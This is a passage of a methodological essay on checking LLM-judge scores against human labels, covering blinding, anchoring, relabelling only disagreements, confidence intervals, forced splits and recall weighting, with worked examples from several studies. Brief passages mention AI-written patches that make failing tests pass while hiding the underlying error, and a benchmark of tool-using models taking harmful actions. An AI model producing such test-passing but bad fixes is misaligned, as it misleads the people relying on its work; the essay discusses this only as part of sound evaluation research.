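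Contradiction avoidance scores are skewed in the other direction, with 97.7% of issues at 5 and at most 73 in the low group. The five high-scored issues were almost certainly 5s, and probably easy to sort. A few mistakes could affect the low group most. If GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged a contradiction in 1% of all issues and scored them low, those 32 false alarms would make up at least 43% of the low group. Checking five low-scored issues isn't enough to distinguish a scorer with that error rate from a much better one.

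Other criteria fall between these cases. For risk anticipation, more than half the issues got a 0 and only 8.3% got a 3 or more. The share of 0s was 64% for migration awareness, 45% for context setup and 26% for dependency awareness. As that share falls, five issues drawn at random from the low group would include more that at least touch on the subject. Sayagh's overall precision of 88.75% combines all these levels of difficulty. Listing the sampled issues' scores would let readers see how many were 3s and 4s and judge how hard the test was.

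Sayagh also compares extreme groups in his results. Among the criteria associated with more merging, 118 issues scored high on all of them and 292 scored low on all of them. The merge rates were 77.11% and 45.91%, a gap of about 31 points, while the largest gap for any one of these criteria was 16.65 points. Together, the two groups contain only 13% of the issues. The 31-point gap is between the best and worst issues, and most developers who improve an issue will make a much smaller change.

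### Precision with and without the contested patches

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures for the effect of leaving out hard items. The study used 115 patches, code changes meant to fix a bug, that an AI agent at Google had written. All of them made a previously failing test pass, but a patch can do that and still be a bad fix, for instance by hiding an error without removing its cause. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, called each patch valid or invalid using a rubric specific to that bug, which the model had drafted and human developers had corrected.

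Three of the researchers independently labelled every patch with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed unanimously on 81 patches and discussed the other 34 until they reached a consensus. Shi and colleagues report the judge's results for the unanimous patches and for the full set, so readers can work out the results for the contested patches by subtracting the counts.

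| | Unanimous (81) | Contested (34) | All (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge said valid, people agreed | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| Judge said valid, people disagreed | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| **Precision** | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| **Recall** | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| **Kappa** | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

If Shi and colleagues had reported only the unanimous patches, readers would have expected four out of five "valid" verdicts to be right, but on the contested patches fewer than two out of five were. The judge matched the consensus on 19 of the 34 contested patches, whereas calling all of them invalid would have matched it on 25. Recall was nearly the same for both groups because the judge rarely rejected a good patch. Its main error was accepting bad patches, most of which were contested.

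Contested patches differ somewhat from issues with a score of 3 or 4, because the judge here gave only a yes or a no and people disagree for several reasons. For 15 of the 34 patches, the disagreement arose because raters had overlooked or misapplied a requirement in the rubric, which may reflect the raters' attention more than the patch. Even so, researchers who label a random sample and then discard the items that people disagreed on still end up with a sample of clear cases.

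How well a judge appears to perform can also depend on which items the sample is drawn from. The agent had produced 1,000 patches for 50 bugs, and 504 of them passed the test. Shi and colleagues sampled only from those 504, taking at most three different patches per bug. The sample seems representative in at least one respect, since the judge accepted 55% of it and 57% of the 504. The 496 patches that failed the test were presumably easier to reject, so including them would probably have made the judge look better. Whether to include them depends on the judge's purpose. This judge was meant to catch bad patches that tests had missed, so leaving them out was right.

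### Fifty passes and fifty fails

Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, deliberately checked equal numbers of passes and fails from an LLM judge. They had language models turn written rules for customer contact centers, such as when to move a caller to another queue, into workflows that software can run. Another LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether each workflow was valid. Four models each used four methods on 635 rules, producing 10,160 workflows, and the judge passed 77% of them. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 passes and 50 fails without seeing its verdicts. Their labels matched the judge's on 91 of 100 workflows, for a kappa of 0.82.

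They chose equal numbers of passes and failures "to neutralize the prevalence effect on κ" (kappa). If a judge passes half the items, chance agreement is 50% no matter how the people split them. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of 0.82. If 77% of the sample had been passes and the judge had still been wrong on 9% of the passes and 9% of the failures, chance agreement would have been about 62% and kappa about 0.76. A balanced sample therefore makes it easier to compare kappas between studies with different pass rates.

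The drawback is that the 0.82 applies to a sample artificially balanced between passes and fails. The 91% agreement applies to all 10,160 workflows only if the judge is about equally accurate on both, and Iyer and colleagues don't report how many of the nine disagreements fell in each group.

They did take care to include difficult items. Besides balancing the verdicts, they spread the sample over the four models, the four methods and rules of different complexity. Thirty-seven of the 100 workflows came from rules with ten or more pairs of conditions and actions, where the models made the most mistakes. Researchers can't look for 3s and 4s when a judge gives only pass or fail, but they can still sample by something else that makes items hard, such as the complexity of the rule.

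## Labelling without seeing the model's scores

What labellers can see affects the labels they give. Suppose a spreadsheet shows an issue next to the LLM's scope score of 4 and a sentence explaining that the work fits into one change. A labeller who would have called the issue badly scoped may go along with the 4. People's judgments drift towards the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. The more the labels follow the scores, the less comparing the two can show about the LLM's scoring.

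Medical researchers face the same problem. One item on a University of California, San Francisco checklist for studies of test accuracy is whether the people who established the correct diagnosis were "blinded to results of the test being evaluated".

### What to hide

The score is only one of the things that can influence a labeller.

| What the labeller sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The LLM's score | The label drifts towards the score |
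| The LLM's explanation | The labeller notices the evidence for the score and overlooks the evidence against it |
| The item's group | The labeller learns which side of the cut-off the score is on, for instance because a file lists the five high-scored issues first |
| The item's source | The reputation of an author, project or model counts as quality |
| The study's hypothesis | The labeller favors the result that the researchers hope for |

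People labelling GitHub issues should not see the outcome either. An issue's page on GitHub usually shows the linked pull request and whether developers merged it. A labeller who sees that Copilot succeeded with an issue might call it well scoped partly for that reason, so the labels would partly reflect merging instead of scope. Sayagh reports that he labelled without looking at the LLM's predictions, but he does not report whether he could see the outcomes.

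The safest way to hide information from a labeller is to leave it out of their file. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged a language model's answers under two experimental conditions. The outside annotator's form left out the name of the condition and the results of an automatic filter, so the blinding did not depend on the annotator following an instruction.

Hiding a score is a stronger safeguard than telling a labeller to ignore it, at least when the labeller is another LLM. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges items with earlier labels attached. Wrong labels prevented 48% of error corrections and flipped about 10% of correct judgments towards the wrong answer. Warning the judges to disregard the attached information did not reduce the total effect. Researchers who use a second model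 to check the first should remove the first model's scores from the second model's prompt.

### A check that hid the model, the condition and the scores

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied how expectations affect people's opinions of LLMs. They gave each of 162 people one of six models and three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, everyone read a page introducing their model. For a third of them, the page described a stronger model than the one they got, and for another third, it described a weaker one.

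Before using their model, people who had read a description of a stronger model rated its intelligence 5.46 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for people who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. Yet the quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not on the description. Ratings from people who know which model they are judging may therefore partly reflect its reputation.

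GPT-5 scored the finished work from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task. To check those scores, Morabito and colleagues had three members of their lab rate 54 pieces of work for each task with the same rubric. The raters saw one piece at a time in an online survey, without being told which model had helped to produce it, which description the participant had read, or how GPT-5 had scored it.

Each omission removed a different risk. A rater who knew the model might have rated GPT-5's acronyms higher, and one who knew the description might have adjusted ratings to fit the expected result. Seeing GPT-5's scores could have anchored the ratings. The raters knew the project's general aims, but they couldn't easily act on that knowledge without knowing which work came from which condition.

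The correlation between GPT-5's ranking of the work and the raters' average ranking was only 0.301, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was highest for images (0.575), which raters could compare with a target, and lowest for acronyms (0.156), where they had to decide what was funny. The average correlation between two human raters was about the same (0.298), although this comparison slightly favors GPT-5 because the average of three raters' rankings is less noisy than one rater's ranking.

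Morabito and colleagues point out that anonymity fails when people can recognize a model from its output. Someone labelling GitHub issues might likewise recognize AI-written text by its headings and bullet points, or a well-known project by its function names, even after the author and project names are removed.

### When annotators saw the model's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured what happens without blinding, in an experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The annotators did thematic coding of conversations, reading each quote and ticking every theme that applied. The main material was 200 quotes from group discussions in New York about COVID-19, with 20 themes such as family and friends as an influence on health decisions.

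Each annotator worked with one version of the form:

- The control version showed only the quote and the themes.
- A text version added "Suggested tags:" and the themes that GPT-4 had chosen.
- Another text version was the same except that it said "Suggested tags from AI:".
- A highlighted version marked GPT-4's choices among the answer options.

Five people annotated each quote in each version. Schroeder and colleagues then calculated how many of GPT-4's themes the annotators had also chosen.

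| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

With the annotators' choices as the reference labels, these percentages are GPT-4's precision, averaged over the quotes. GPT-4's answers were the same in every version, but its precision at the usual threshold of three annotators doubled when the annotators saw those answers. The ranges cover all three kinds of suggestion, so telling annotators that the tags came from AI did little to reduce this effect. A majority vote of five people didn't help much either, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

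The models' F1 scores rose too. F1 combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, which is high only if both are high. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The change varied by theme. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for health education and support, but was 0.81 both times for discussion of the post-pandemic future.

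GPT-4's text suggestions could also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the conversations. In the control version, only 4 of the 200 quotes were labelled as mentioning basing health decisions on data, the fewest for any personal motivation. With the suggestions, the number was 19, tied for second among those motivations.

The annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions don't seem to have been careless. They spent 66 to 79 seconds per quote on average, compared with 54 in the control version, though they also had to rate the suggestions. They did not fail the comprehension checks significantly more often than the control group, and they felt more confident in their answers.

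Some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, so part of the added agreement may reflect better labels. The experiment can't show how much, because the control labels may also have been wrong. Even if a model's suggestions improve the labels, those labels can't serve as an independent test of that model. The size of the effect may differ in software engineering, because Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task and used crowdworkers, and they note that specialists might respond differently.

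Seeing a model's output may well influence specialists too. In *ROBoto2* (2025), experts assessed the risk of bias in clinical trials by reviewing and editing a model's output. The researchers could count the edits, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule out an influence on the answers the experts left unchanged.

### Asking experts whether they agree

Some researchers deliberately show labellers the model's scores. In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small AI models on questions about photographs of products, such as whether a bottle is cracked. GPT-5 gave each answer five scores from 1 to 5: technical accuracy, comprehensiveness, relevance, style and clarity, and an overall score. Five experts then checked its judgments on a random sample of 370 questions. They saw the reference answer, the tested model's answer, and GPT-5's score and explanation. They recorded whether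 they agreed with the score and gave a reason when they didn't. They agreed 93.8% of the time.

Arunan and colleagues considered blind scoring and recognized that it would minimize anchoring, but decided against it because assigning five related scores to hundreds of answers is tedious and tiring. Using fewer questions would have reduced the work, but they worried that the sample would become too small. These concerns are reasonable, since a tired expert's blind scores may be unreliable.

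Even apart from anchoring, the 93.8% isn't equivalent to a blind agreement rate. In one example, a model correctly described a chip on the rim of a bottle but didn't say where on the rim it was. GPT-5 gave the answer a 4 overall and explained the deduction. An expert scoring blind might have given it a 3 or a 5 but still considered a 4 acceptable. If, for example, the experts' own scores would have matched GPT-5's for 60% of answers and been within one point for 94%, asking them to agree or disagree could produce any figure from 60% to 94%, depending on how often they accepted a one-point difference.

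Disagreeing also took more work, because it required a reason. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed an AI system's readings of emission tables. When they had to correct each reading they marked as wrong, they made significantly fewer corrections and missed more errors. People with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate overall, mainly because they missed fewer errors. The task had objective answers, so anchoring and reluctance to do extra work can matter even when people can read the right answer in the source.

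Arunan and colleagues did take one precaution against anchoring. None of the five experts were among the twelve who had verified the questions and reference answers. This kept people from defending answers they had helped to write, but it didn't hide GPT-5's scores from them.

The check provides some evidence that GPT-5's scores were rarely so unreasonable that an expert would object after reading its explanation. It would have been more informative with a control, in which the researchers secretly raised or lowered some scores by two points and measured how often the experts agreed with those too.

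Along with its five scores, GPT-5 gave each answer a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was accurate. The experts could have made just that one judgment per answer without seeing GPT-5's, which would have been a less tiring blind check. Another compromise is to hide the model's output until annotators have made their own initial judgments, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which covers the labelling of speakers' attributes in several languages. Researchers can then measure agreement on the initial labels and still use the model's answers to find mistakes.

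### What a blind labeller still knows

A blinded labeller may still be an atypical reader. Sayagh wrote the 32 criteria in GPT-5-mini's prompt and, as the sole author, probably labelled the issues too. If so, his labels test whether the model applied the criteria as he meant them. Another developer might read "free of unrelated goals" more strictly or more loosely.

Someone who designed the scorer may also remember some of its output. Researchers usually read scored examples while they refine a prompt, and if they later label one of those issues, the label is not fully blind. They can avoid this by keeping those issues out of the sample, or by having someone who did not help write the rubric do the labelling.

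Relying on a single labeller creates a further problem. Suppose both the person and the LLM tend to call long issues badly scoped. They will then agree on issues that are long only because of an error log, and both will be wrong, even though neither influenced the other. A second person might not share that habit, and the two people's disagreement would reveal it.

In the GitHub-issue study, the labeller also knew that five of every ten issues belonged in the high group, a number that came from the scorer. Suppose all ten issues are badly scoped, but the scorer rated five of them too high. A labeller who could put any number of issues in each group would call all ten low, and the scorer's precision for the high group would be zero. A labeller who has to put five in the high group will choose the five least bad, which may be the same five the scorer chose. Researchers can avoid this by varying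 the number of high-scored issues from batch to batch and not telling the labeller what it is.

### Relabelling only where the labels disagree

Sayagh's second round covered only the seven criteria with at least four mismatches. On those criteria, the errors in each group fell from 15 to 5. He did this round blind too, but the scores could still influence the result in two ways.

The labeller could infer from the need for a second sorting that many of his first labels had disagreed with the scores. This gave him a reason to move any issue he remembered hesitating over. The rule also did not require a second sorting for the other 25 criteria. Their labels matched the scores on 224 of 250 issues, and nobody checked whether some of those matches happened by chance.

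Annotators can agree on a label and both be wrong. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts by the kind of anxiety they expressed and agreed on 511. The researchers reviewed the agreements as well as the disagreements and changed 120 of the 511 labels (23.5%), which they would have missed if they had reviewed only the disagreements. Nearly half of those changes came from one rule about news reports, so the mistaken agreement was partly due to a shared misunderstanding rather than chance.

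Relabelling only the mismatches raises agreement even if the labels are random. Suppose someone labels 100 issues as high or low by tossing a coin, and 50 labels match the LLM's. If they toss again for the other 50, about 25 of those will now match, and agreement rises to about 75%. Another round would bring it to about 88%. Tossing again for all 100 would have left agreement at about 50%.

In general, if the share of matches is *a* at first, and a share *q* of the reopened labels then match, the new agreement rate is

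*a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

This can't be lower than *a*, because the procedure never reopens a match.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) defines it as comparing a new test with an existing, imperfect one, treating shared results as correct, and using a third test to resolve disagreements.

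Hadgu (1996) raised the problem in the *Lancet* in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, using DNA-based tests for chlamydia as an example. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias is usually positive, so the new test looks better than it is. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* states that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis for this reason.

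Retesting samples with conflicting results can change accuracy figures considerably when a study has few positive samples. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* evaluated a test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia. For one of them, the new test was positive for 10 of the 11 samples that were positive by the existing method, a sensitivity of 91%, and negative for 45 of the 47 that were negative, a specificity of 96%. After the researchers retested the samples with conflicting results, both figures were 100%.

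A consensus rule can have the same effect. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, the reference result for several viruses was whatever two of three tests reported, and one of the three was the test under evaluation. When it agreed with the existing test, a third test could not have changed the reference result.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a third test more carefully. The third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the existing one in the other 31. The researchers reported these numbers but did not use them to change any results, because they had run the third test only on disagreements and it could also be wrong.

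Sayagh's procedure was milder than discrepant analysis because he sorted all ten issues of a criterion again, including those that had matched. If the sortings were completely random, his rule would raise precision only from 50% to about 53%, since most criteria would qualify for a second sorting. But his first sorting was much better than random, so the criteria that qualified could have been those that matched poorly by chance.

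The first sorting left 28 swapped pairs across 32 criteria, or 0.875 per criterion. If all the criteria were equally hard and the second sorting was no more careful than the first, it should also leave 0.875 per criterion on average, regardless of how many each criterion had the first time.

| | First sorting | Fresh sorting, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The 7 criteria with two or more swapped pairs | 15 | 6 |
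| The other 25 criteria | 13 | 22 |
| **Total** | 28 | 28 |

Replacing only the results for the seven criteria would leave about 19 swapped pairs and a precision of 88%. Sayagh ended up with 18 swapped pairs and a precision of 88.75%, so luck could account for nearly all of the improvement.

The first-round results also look much as they would if the criteria were equally hard. If 28 swapped pairs fell on 32 criteria at random, about 13 criteria would have none, 12 would have one, 5 would have two and 2 would have more. The actual counts were 12, 13, 6 and 1.

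The drop in errors from 15 to 5 is not enough evidence that the second sorting was more careful, but it may have been. Some criteria are probably harder than others, and a person who sorts the same issues twice will tend to repeat some mistakes. If the second sorting was only as careful as the first, both effects would have made the errors fall less than in this calculation.

### When a second look helps

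There are good reasons to doubt first labels. Sorting hundreds of issues is repetitive, and tired people overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators labelled over 10,000 instances, and the model found some examples they had missed. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which they had not marked as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. On Sayagh's seven criteria, the first labels matched the scores little better than chance, which was a sensible reason to look again.

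Mistakes in the labels can also make a good scorer look worse than it is. Suppose a person labels 90% of issues correctly and makes mistakes independently of the scorer. The table shows how often the labels would match each of two scorers, one right on 85% of issues and the other on 60%.

| Labels used for the comparison | Scorer right on 85% | Scorer right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 78% | 58% |
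| First labels, with mismatches relabelled | 87% | 67% |
| Majority of three labels for every issue | 83% | 59% |

The first labels understate both scorers' accuracy. Relabelling the mismatches overstates it, especially for the worse scorer, because that scorer makes more mistakes that a second wrong label can turn into matches. Using three independent labels for every issue gives figures close to the true accuracy without exceeding it, but takes three times as much labelling.

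A remedy that takes less work is to relabel the mismatches and a random share of the matches. Suppose 80 of 100 labels match the scores. A person relabels all 20 mismatches and 20 randomly chosen matches, mixed together so that the person can't tell which is which. Afterwards, 10 of the mismatches match and 2 of the 20 matches no longer do. That suggests that about 8 of all 80 matches would have changed, so the estimated agreement rate is 80 + 10 − 8, or 82%. Relabelling only the mismatches would have given 90%. Sayagh could have done something similar by re-sorting seven of the other 25 criteria, chosen at random.

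Researchers can also have a second person label every item without seeing the scores or the first person's labels. If the two disagree, a third can decide. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) used this approach to check 100 pairs of papers in which an LLM had identified a dispute about who had an idea first. Two people labelled every pair, and a third, who couldn't see their labels, reviewed the 63 pairs on which they had disagreed about anything. By majority, 59 of the 100 disputes were genuine. Labels that the first two people agreed on could still be wrong, but the review didn't systematically favour the LLM, because pairs were chosen for it when the two people disagreed with each other, not when they disagreed with the LLM.

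Whichever remedy researchers choose, they should keep the original labels and report how well those agreed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports that its two annotators agreed 84% of the time before they settled their differences. The researchers also released the individual labels and the rules for reconciling them, so readers can see which answers changed.

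## What the precision figure shows and leaves out

Sayagh's final precision of 88.75% condenses 320 blind judgements, ten for each of 32 criteria. Added up, they give this table.

| | Labelled high | Labelled low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM score 4–5** | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| **LLM score 0–3** | 18 | 142 | 160 |
| **Total** | 160 | 160 | 320 |

Precision is 142/160, or 88.75%, in both groups, because each swapped pair in a forced split removes one match from each group. The columns also add up to 160 each, so recall, specificity and overall agreement in this sample are 88.75% too, although these figures usually differ.

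### How far the figure is from guessing

With half the issues in each group, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is

(0.8875 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.775

For the first round, with a precision of 82.5%, kappa is 0.65. The second sorting looks like a bigger change in kappa than in precision, because kappa excludes the half of the labels that the scorer would have matched by chance.

### How much luck is in 142 out of 160

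A different sample of issues would have given a somewhat higher or lower precision figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value.

The textbook formula for a percentage works badly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. If every item is correct, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if five out of five proved perfection. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

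( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of items and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 142 out of 160 it runs from about 83% to 93%, or from 0.66 to 0.86 in terms of kappa. It would be wrong to use 320 for *n*, because every mismatch in one group forces a mismatch in the other. That would shrink the interval to 85–92% without any additional evidence.

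Sayagh gives no confidence interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that evaluations with LLM judges typically report a single estimate without one.

The 83–93% interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes 160 independent judgements, but these came in 32 sets, and one person's reading of a criterion can affect every label in its set. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, intervals that ignore such clustering contain the true value less often than they should. If the clustering meant that Sayagh's 160 judgements carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 81–94%. The correction may be smaller, since the first-round mismatches were spread over the criteria roughly as they would be by chance.

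The selective relabelling is a more serious problem. The first-round result of 132 out of 160 (82.5%) has a confidence interval of about 76–88%, and the final 88.75% lies just above it. All ten additional matches came from the seven criteria that Sayagh sorted again because they had matched poorly. A confidence interval accounts for random variation in sampling, but not for the effect of choosing which labels to redo.

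Including more issues would not have fixed this either. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that a larger study does not reduce bias. The guidance singles out discrepant analysis, in which researchers recheck only the disagreements, but it accepts rechecking them together with a random sample of the agreements if researchers adjust the formulas for that design.

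An interval also requires a random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing model outputs with few human labels, distinguishes what the labels establish by themselves from what the sampling method adds. By themselves, ten labels establish the quality of those ten issues but not of the other 3,170. We can calculate how far the rest are likely to differ only if the ten were selected at random, and Sayagh doesn't say how he selected his issues within each group.

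### What ten issues say about one criterion

In 1935, Ronald Fisher described an experiment that used a forced split. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She got eight cups, four of each kind, and had to pick out the four of one kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, so someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right.

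There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten issues for the high group. One matches the scorer on all five, 25 match on four, and 100 match on three. The table shows these odds beside Sayagh's final results, with a Wilson interval for each result. The intervals are rough because the five judgements in a forced split are not fully independent.

| High-scored issues labelled high | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing | Criteria with this result | 95% interval for precision |
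|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1/252 (0.4%) | 16 | 57–100% |
| 4 of 5 | 26/252 (10%) | 14 | 38–96% |
| 3 of 5 | 126/252 (50%) | 2 | 23–88% |

The scores as a whole are clearly related to Sayagh's judgement of quality. If the labels had been random on all 32 criteria, about three criteria would have had four or more matches in a single sorting, but Sayagh ended up with 30 such criteria.

The evidence for single criteria is much weaker. The 16 clean criteria meet the standard researchers often use, that chance would produce the result less than 5% of the time, and the other 16 don't. Even the clean ones are only shown to be better than guessing, because a scorer with a precision of 75% would match on all five issues about a quarter of the time. The second sorting weakens the evidence further, because with random labels and a new attempt after every poor result, the chance of ending with at least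 four matches rises from 10% to about 20%.

The pooled 88.75% can't fill this gap. If all 32 criteria had a true precision of 88.75%, one would expect about 18 clean criteria. If half had a precision of 97.5% and the other half 80%, the average would be the same, and one would expect about 19. Sayagh found 16, and with so few issues per criterion, that count can't distinguish between the two cases. The difference would matter a great deal to someone using a single score, because in the second case half the criteria would have eight times the error rate of the other half. Bowyer and colleagues recommend analysing a benchmark's sub-tasks separately for a similar reason, since results from different sub-tasks don't behave like repeated draws from one source.

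A useful figure for one criterion takes far more labels. If people confirmed 36 of 40 high-scored issues, the interval would be about 77–96%. Labelling 40 issues on each side for all 32 criteria would take 2,560 judgements, eight times as many as Sayagh made. His 320 would have been enough for four criteria. If a study's main findings depend on a few criteria, such as scope and self-containment, it might be better to collect enough labels for those and present the rest as exploratory.

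### The right order with the wrong cut-off

A forced split only tests which five issues are better, so it can't detect a scorer that rates every issue too high or too low.

Suppose ten issues deserve these scores for scope, and a lenient scorer gives each of them two points too many:

| | Five weaker issues | Five better issues |
|---|---|---|
| **Deserved score** | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 |
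| **LLM score** | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 |

The labeller picks the same five better issues as the scorer, so precision is 100% in both groups. But none of the ten issues deserves a 4, so precision for the high group would be 0% if the labeller could label freely.

A forced split can also misstate smaller errors. Suppose six of the ten issues are well scoped, and the scorer put five of them in the high group and one in the low group. With free labelling, precision would be 100% for the high group and 80% for the low group. With a forced split, the labeller has to put one of the six in the low group. If they choose the same one the scorer did, the error disappears and both precisions are 100%. If they choose another, both are 80%, so one scoring error lowers both figures.

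How much this matters depends on the claim. A scorer that puts issues in roughly the right order may be enough to show that better-scoped issues lead to more merged pull requests. But estimating how many GitHub issues are well scoped, or advising developers to aim for a 4, requires the cut-off to be in the right place, and Sayagh's check provides hardly any evidence about whether it is.

### The good issues a scorer misses

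From here on, we assume that the labeller was free to put any number of issues in either group, and that precision was still 88.75% for both. Even with that precision, the scorer could be finding far fewer than nine out of ten good issues.

Suppose the scorer puts 300 of the 3,180 issues in the high group. Of those, 88.75% are good, or about 266. Of the 2,880 issues in the low group, 11.25% are scored wrongly, so about 324 good issues are there. The scorer therefore found 266 of about 590 good issues, a recall of 45%.

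A small error rate in a large group can produce more wrong scores than a small group has correct ones. In the table, both precisions stay at 88.75%, and only the number of issues the scorer puts in the high group changes.

| High-scored issues | Good issues found | Good issues missed | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,880 | 2,556 | 34 | 99% | 45% |
| 1,590 | 1,411 | 179 | 89% | 89% |
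| 300 | 266 | 324 | 45% | 99% |
| 21 | 19 | 355 | 5% | 99.9% |

The balanced sample gives the right recall only when the groups are equally large. The bottom row uses the real size of the high group for performance awareness, but it understates recall for that criterion because most of the low-scored issues got a 0 and were probably easy to score correctly. Even if 99% of the low scores were right, though, the scorer would miss about 32 good issues and find 19, a recall of 37%.

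Kappa also changes. In the example with 300 high-scored issues, the scorer agrees with the labeller on 88.75% of the whole collection, the same rate as in the balanced sample. But most issues in the collection belong in the low group, so chance agreement is about 76% and kappa falls from 0.775 to 0.54.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an extreme case of high precision with low recall. A judge looks for rule violations in 1,000 AI responses, 200 of which contain one. It flags 40 responses and is right every time, so its precision is 100%, but it misses the other 160 violations. They argue against choosing a judge by precision or kappa, because both depend on how common violations are in the labelled set. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with that share, as long as the judge's accuracy on each kind of response stays the same. They recommend balanced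 accuracy, which is the average of the two. For the scorer with 300 high-scored issues, it would be 72%.

How much low recall matters depends on how the scores are used. Someone who wants a few good issues as teaching examples can ignore the ones the scorer missed. Low recall matters more to a researcher comparing high-scored with low-scored issues, because the low-scored group then contains many good issues and the two groups are less distinct.

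### Weighting each group by its real size

If labelling was free, researchers can recover recall from the same labels. They multiply each group's result by the number of items that the scorer put in that group:

recall = (*P*<sub>high</sub> × *N*<sub>high</sub>) / (*P*<sub>high</sub> × *N*<sub>high</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>low</sub>) × *N*<sub>low</sub>)

*P* is the precision in a group and *N* is the group's size in the whole collection. The method needs no extra labels, only the group sizes, which are known once scoring is finished. It doesn't work with a forced split, because the number of low-scored issues that end up in the high group depends partly on how many places that group has to fill.

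Liu and Gao used this kind of weighting in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in code. The models received notes from a code-analysis tool, some of them deliberately false, and Liu and Gao wanted to know how often the models rejected the false ones. They used a simple text rule to flag answers that seemed to do so, then drew 40 flagged and 40 unflagged answers to check the rule. Two LLM annotators labelled all 80, and one of the researchers independently labelled 20 of them.

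Liu and Gao weighted the flagged and unflagged answers by how often the rule flagged answers in the full set. A plain average over the 80 answers would have given flagged answers half the weight, whatever their real share. They estimated that the models rejected 43–50% of false assurances that the code was safe and 70–81% of false alarms, depending on the annotator. The rule, too, had high precision (0.97–1.00) but lower recall (0.70–0.76), so counting flagged answers would have understated how often models rejected the notes. Liu and Gao don't say whether they also weighted the recall figure.

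Weighting can also make a scorer look better. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked an LLM judge for a feature of Meta's social network Threads that lets people ask for more or fewer posts on a topic. The judge had called 32,526 request–post pairs relevant, 14,138 partly relevant and 2,212 irrelevant. The researchers drew 90, 120 and 90 pairs from these groups for blind labelling. Labellers agreed that 84 of the 89 usable pairs from the first group were relevant, a precision of 94.4%. But they also found 92 relevant pairs in the other two groups, so the judge had recognized only 84 of the 176 relevant pairs in the unweighted sample, or 48%.

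That 48% is the recall in the sample. Pairs from the two smaller groups made up 70% of the sample but only a third of all 48,876 pairs. Weighting each group by its real size raises recall to roughly 76%. Precision stays at 94.4% because it is calculated from only one group.

The correction can be even larger for specificity. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests whether language models that operate software tools take harmful actions. One person labelled 83 Portuguese cases, and these labels matched the LLM judge's on 74. The agreement of 89.2% and kappa of 0.784 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.90) are almost the same as Sayagh's final figures. In the sample, the judge recognized 36 of 43 harmless responses, a specificity of 84%.

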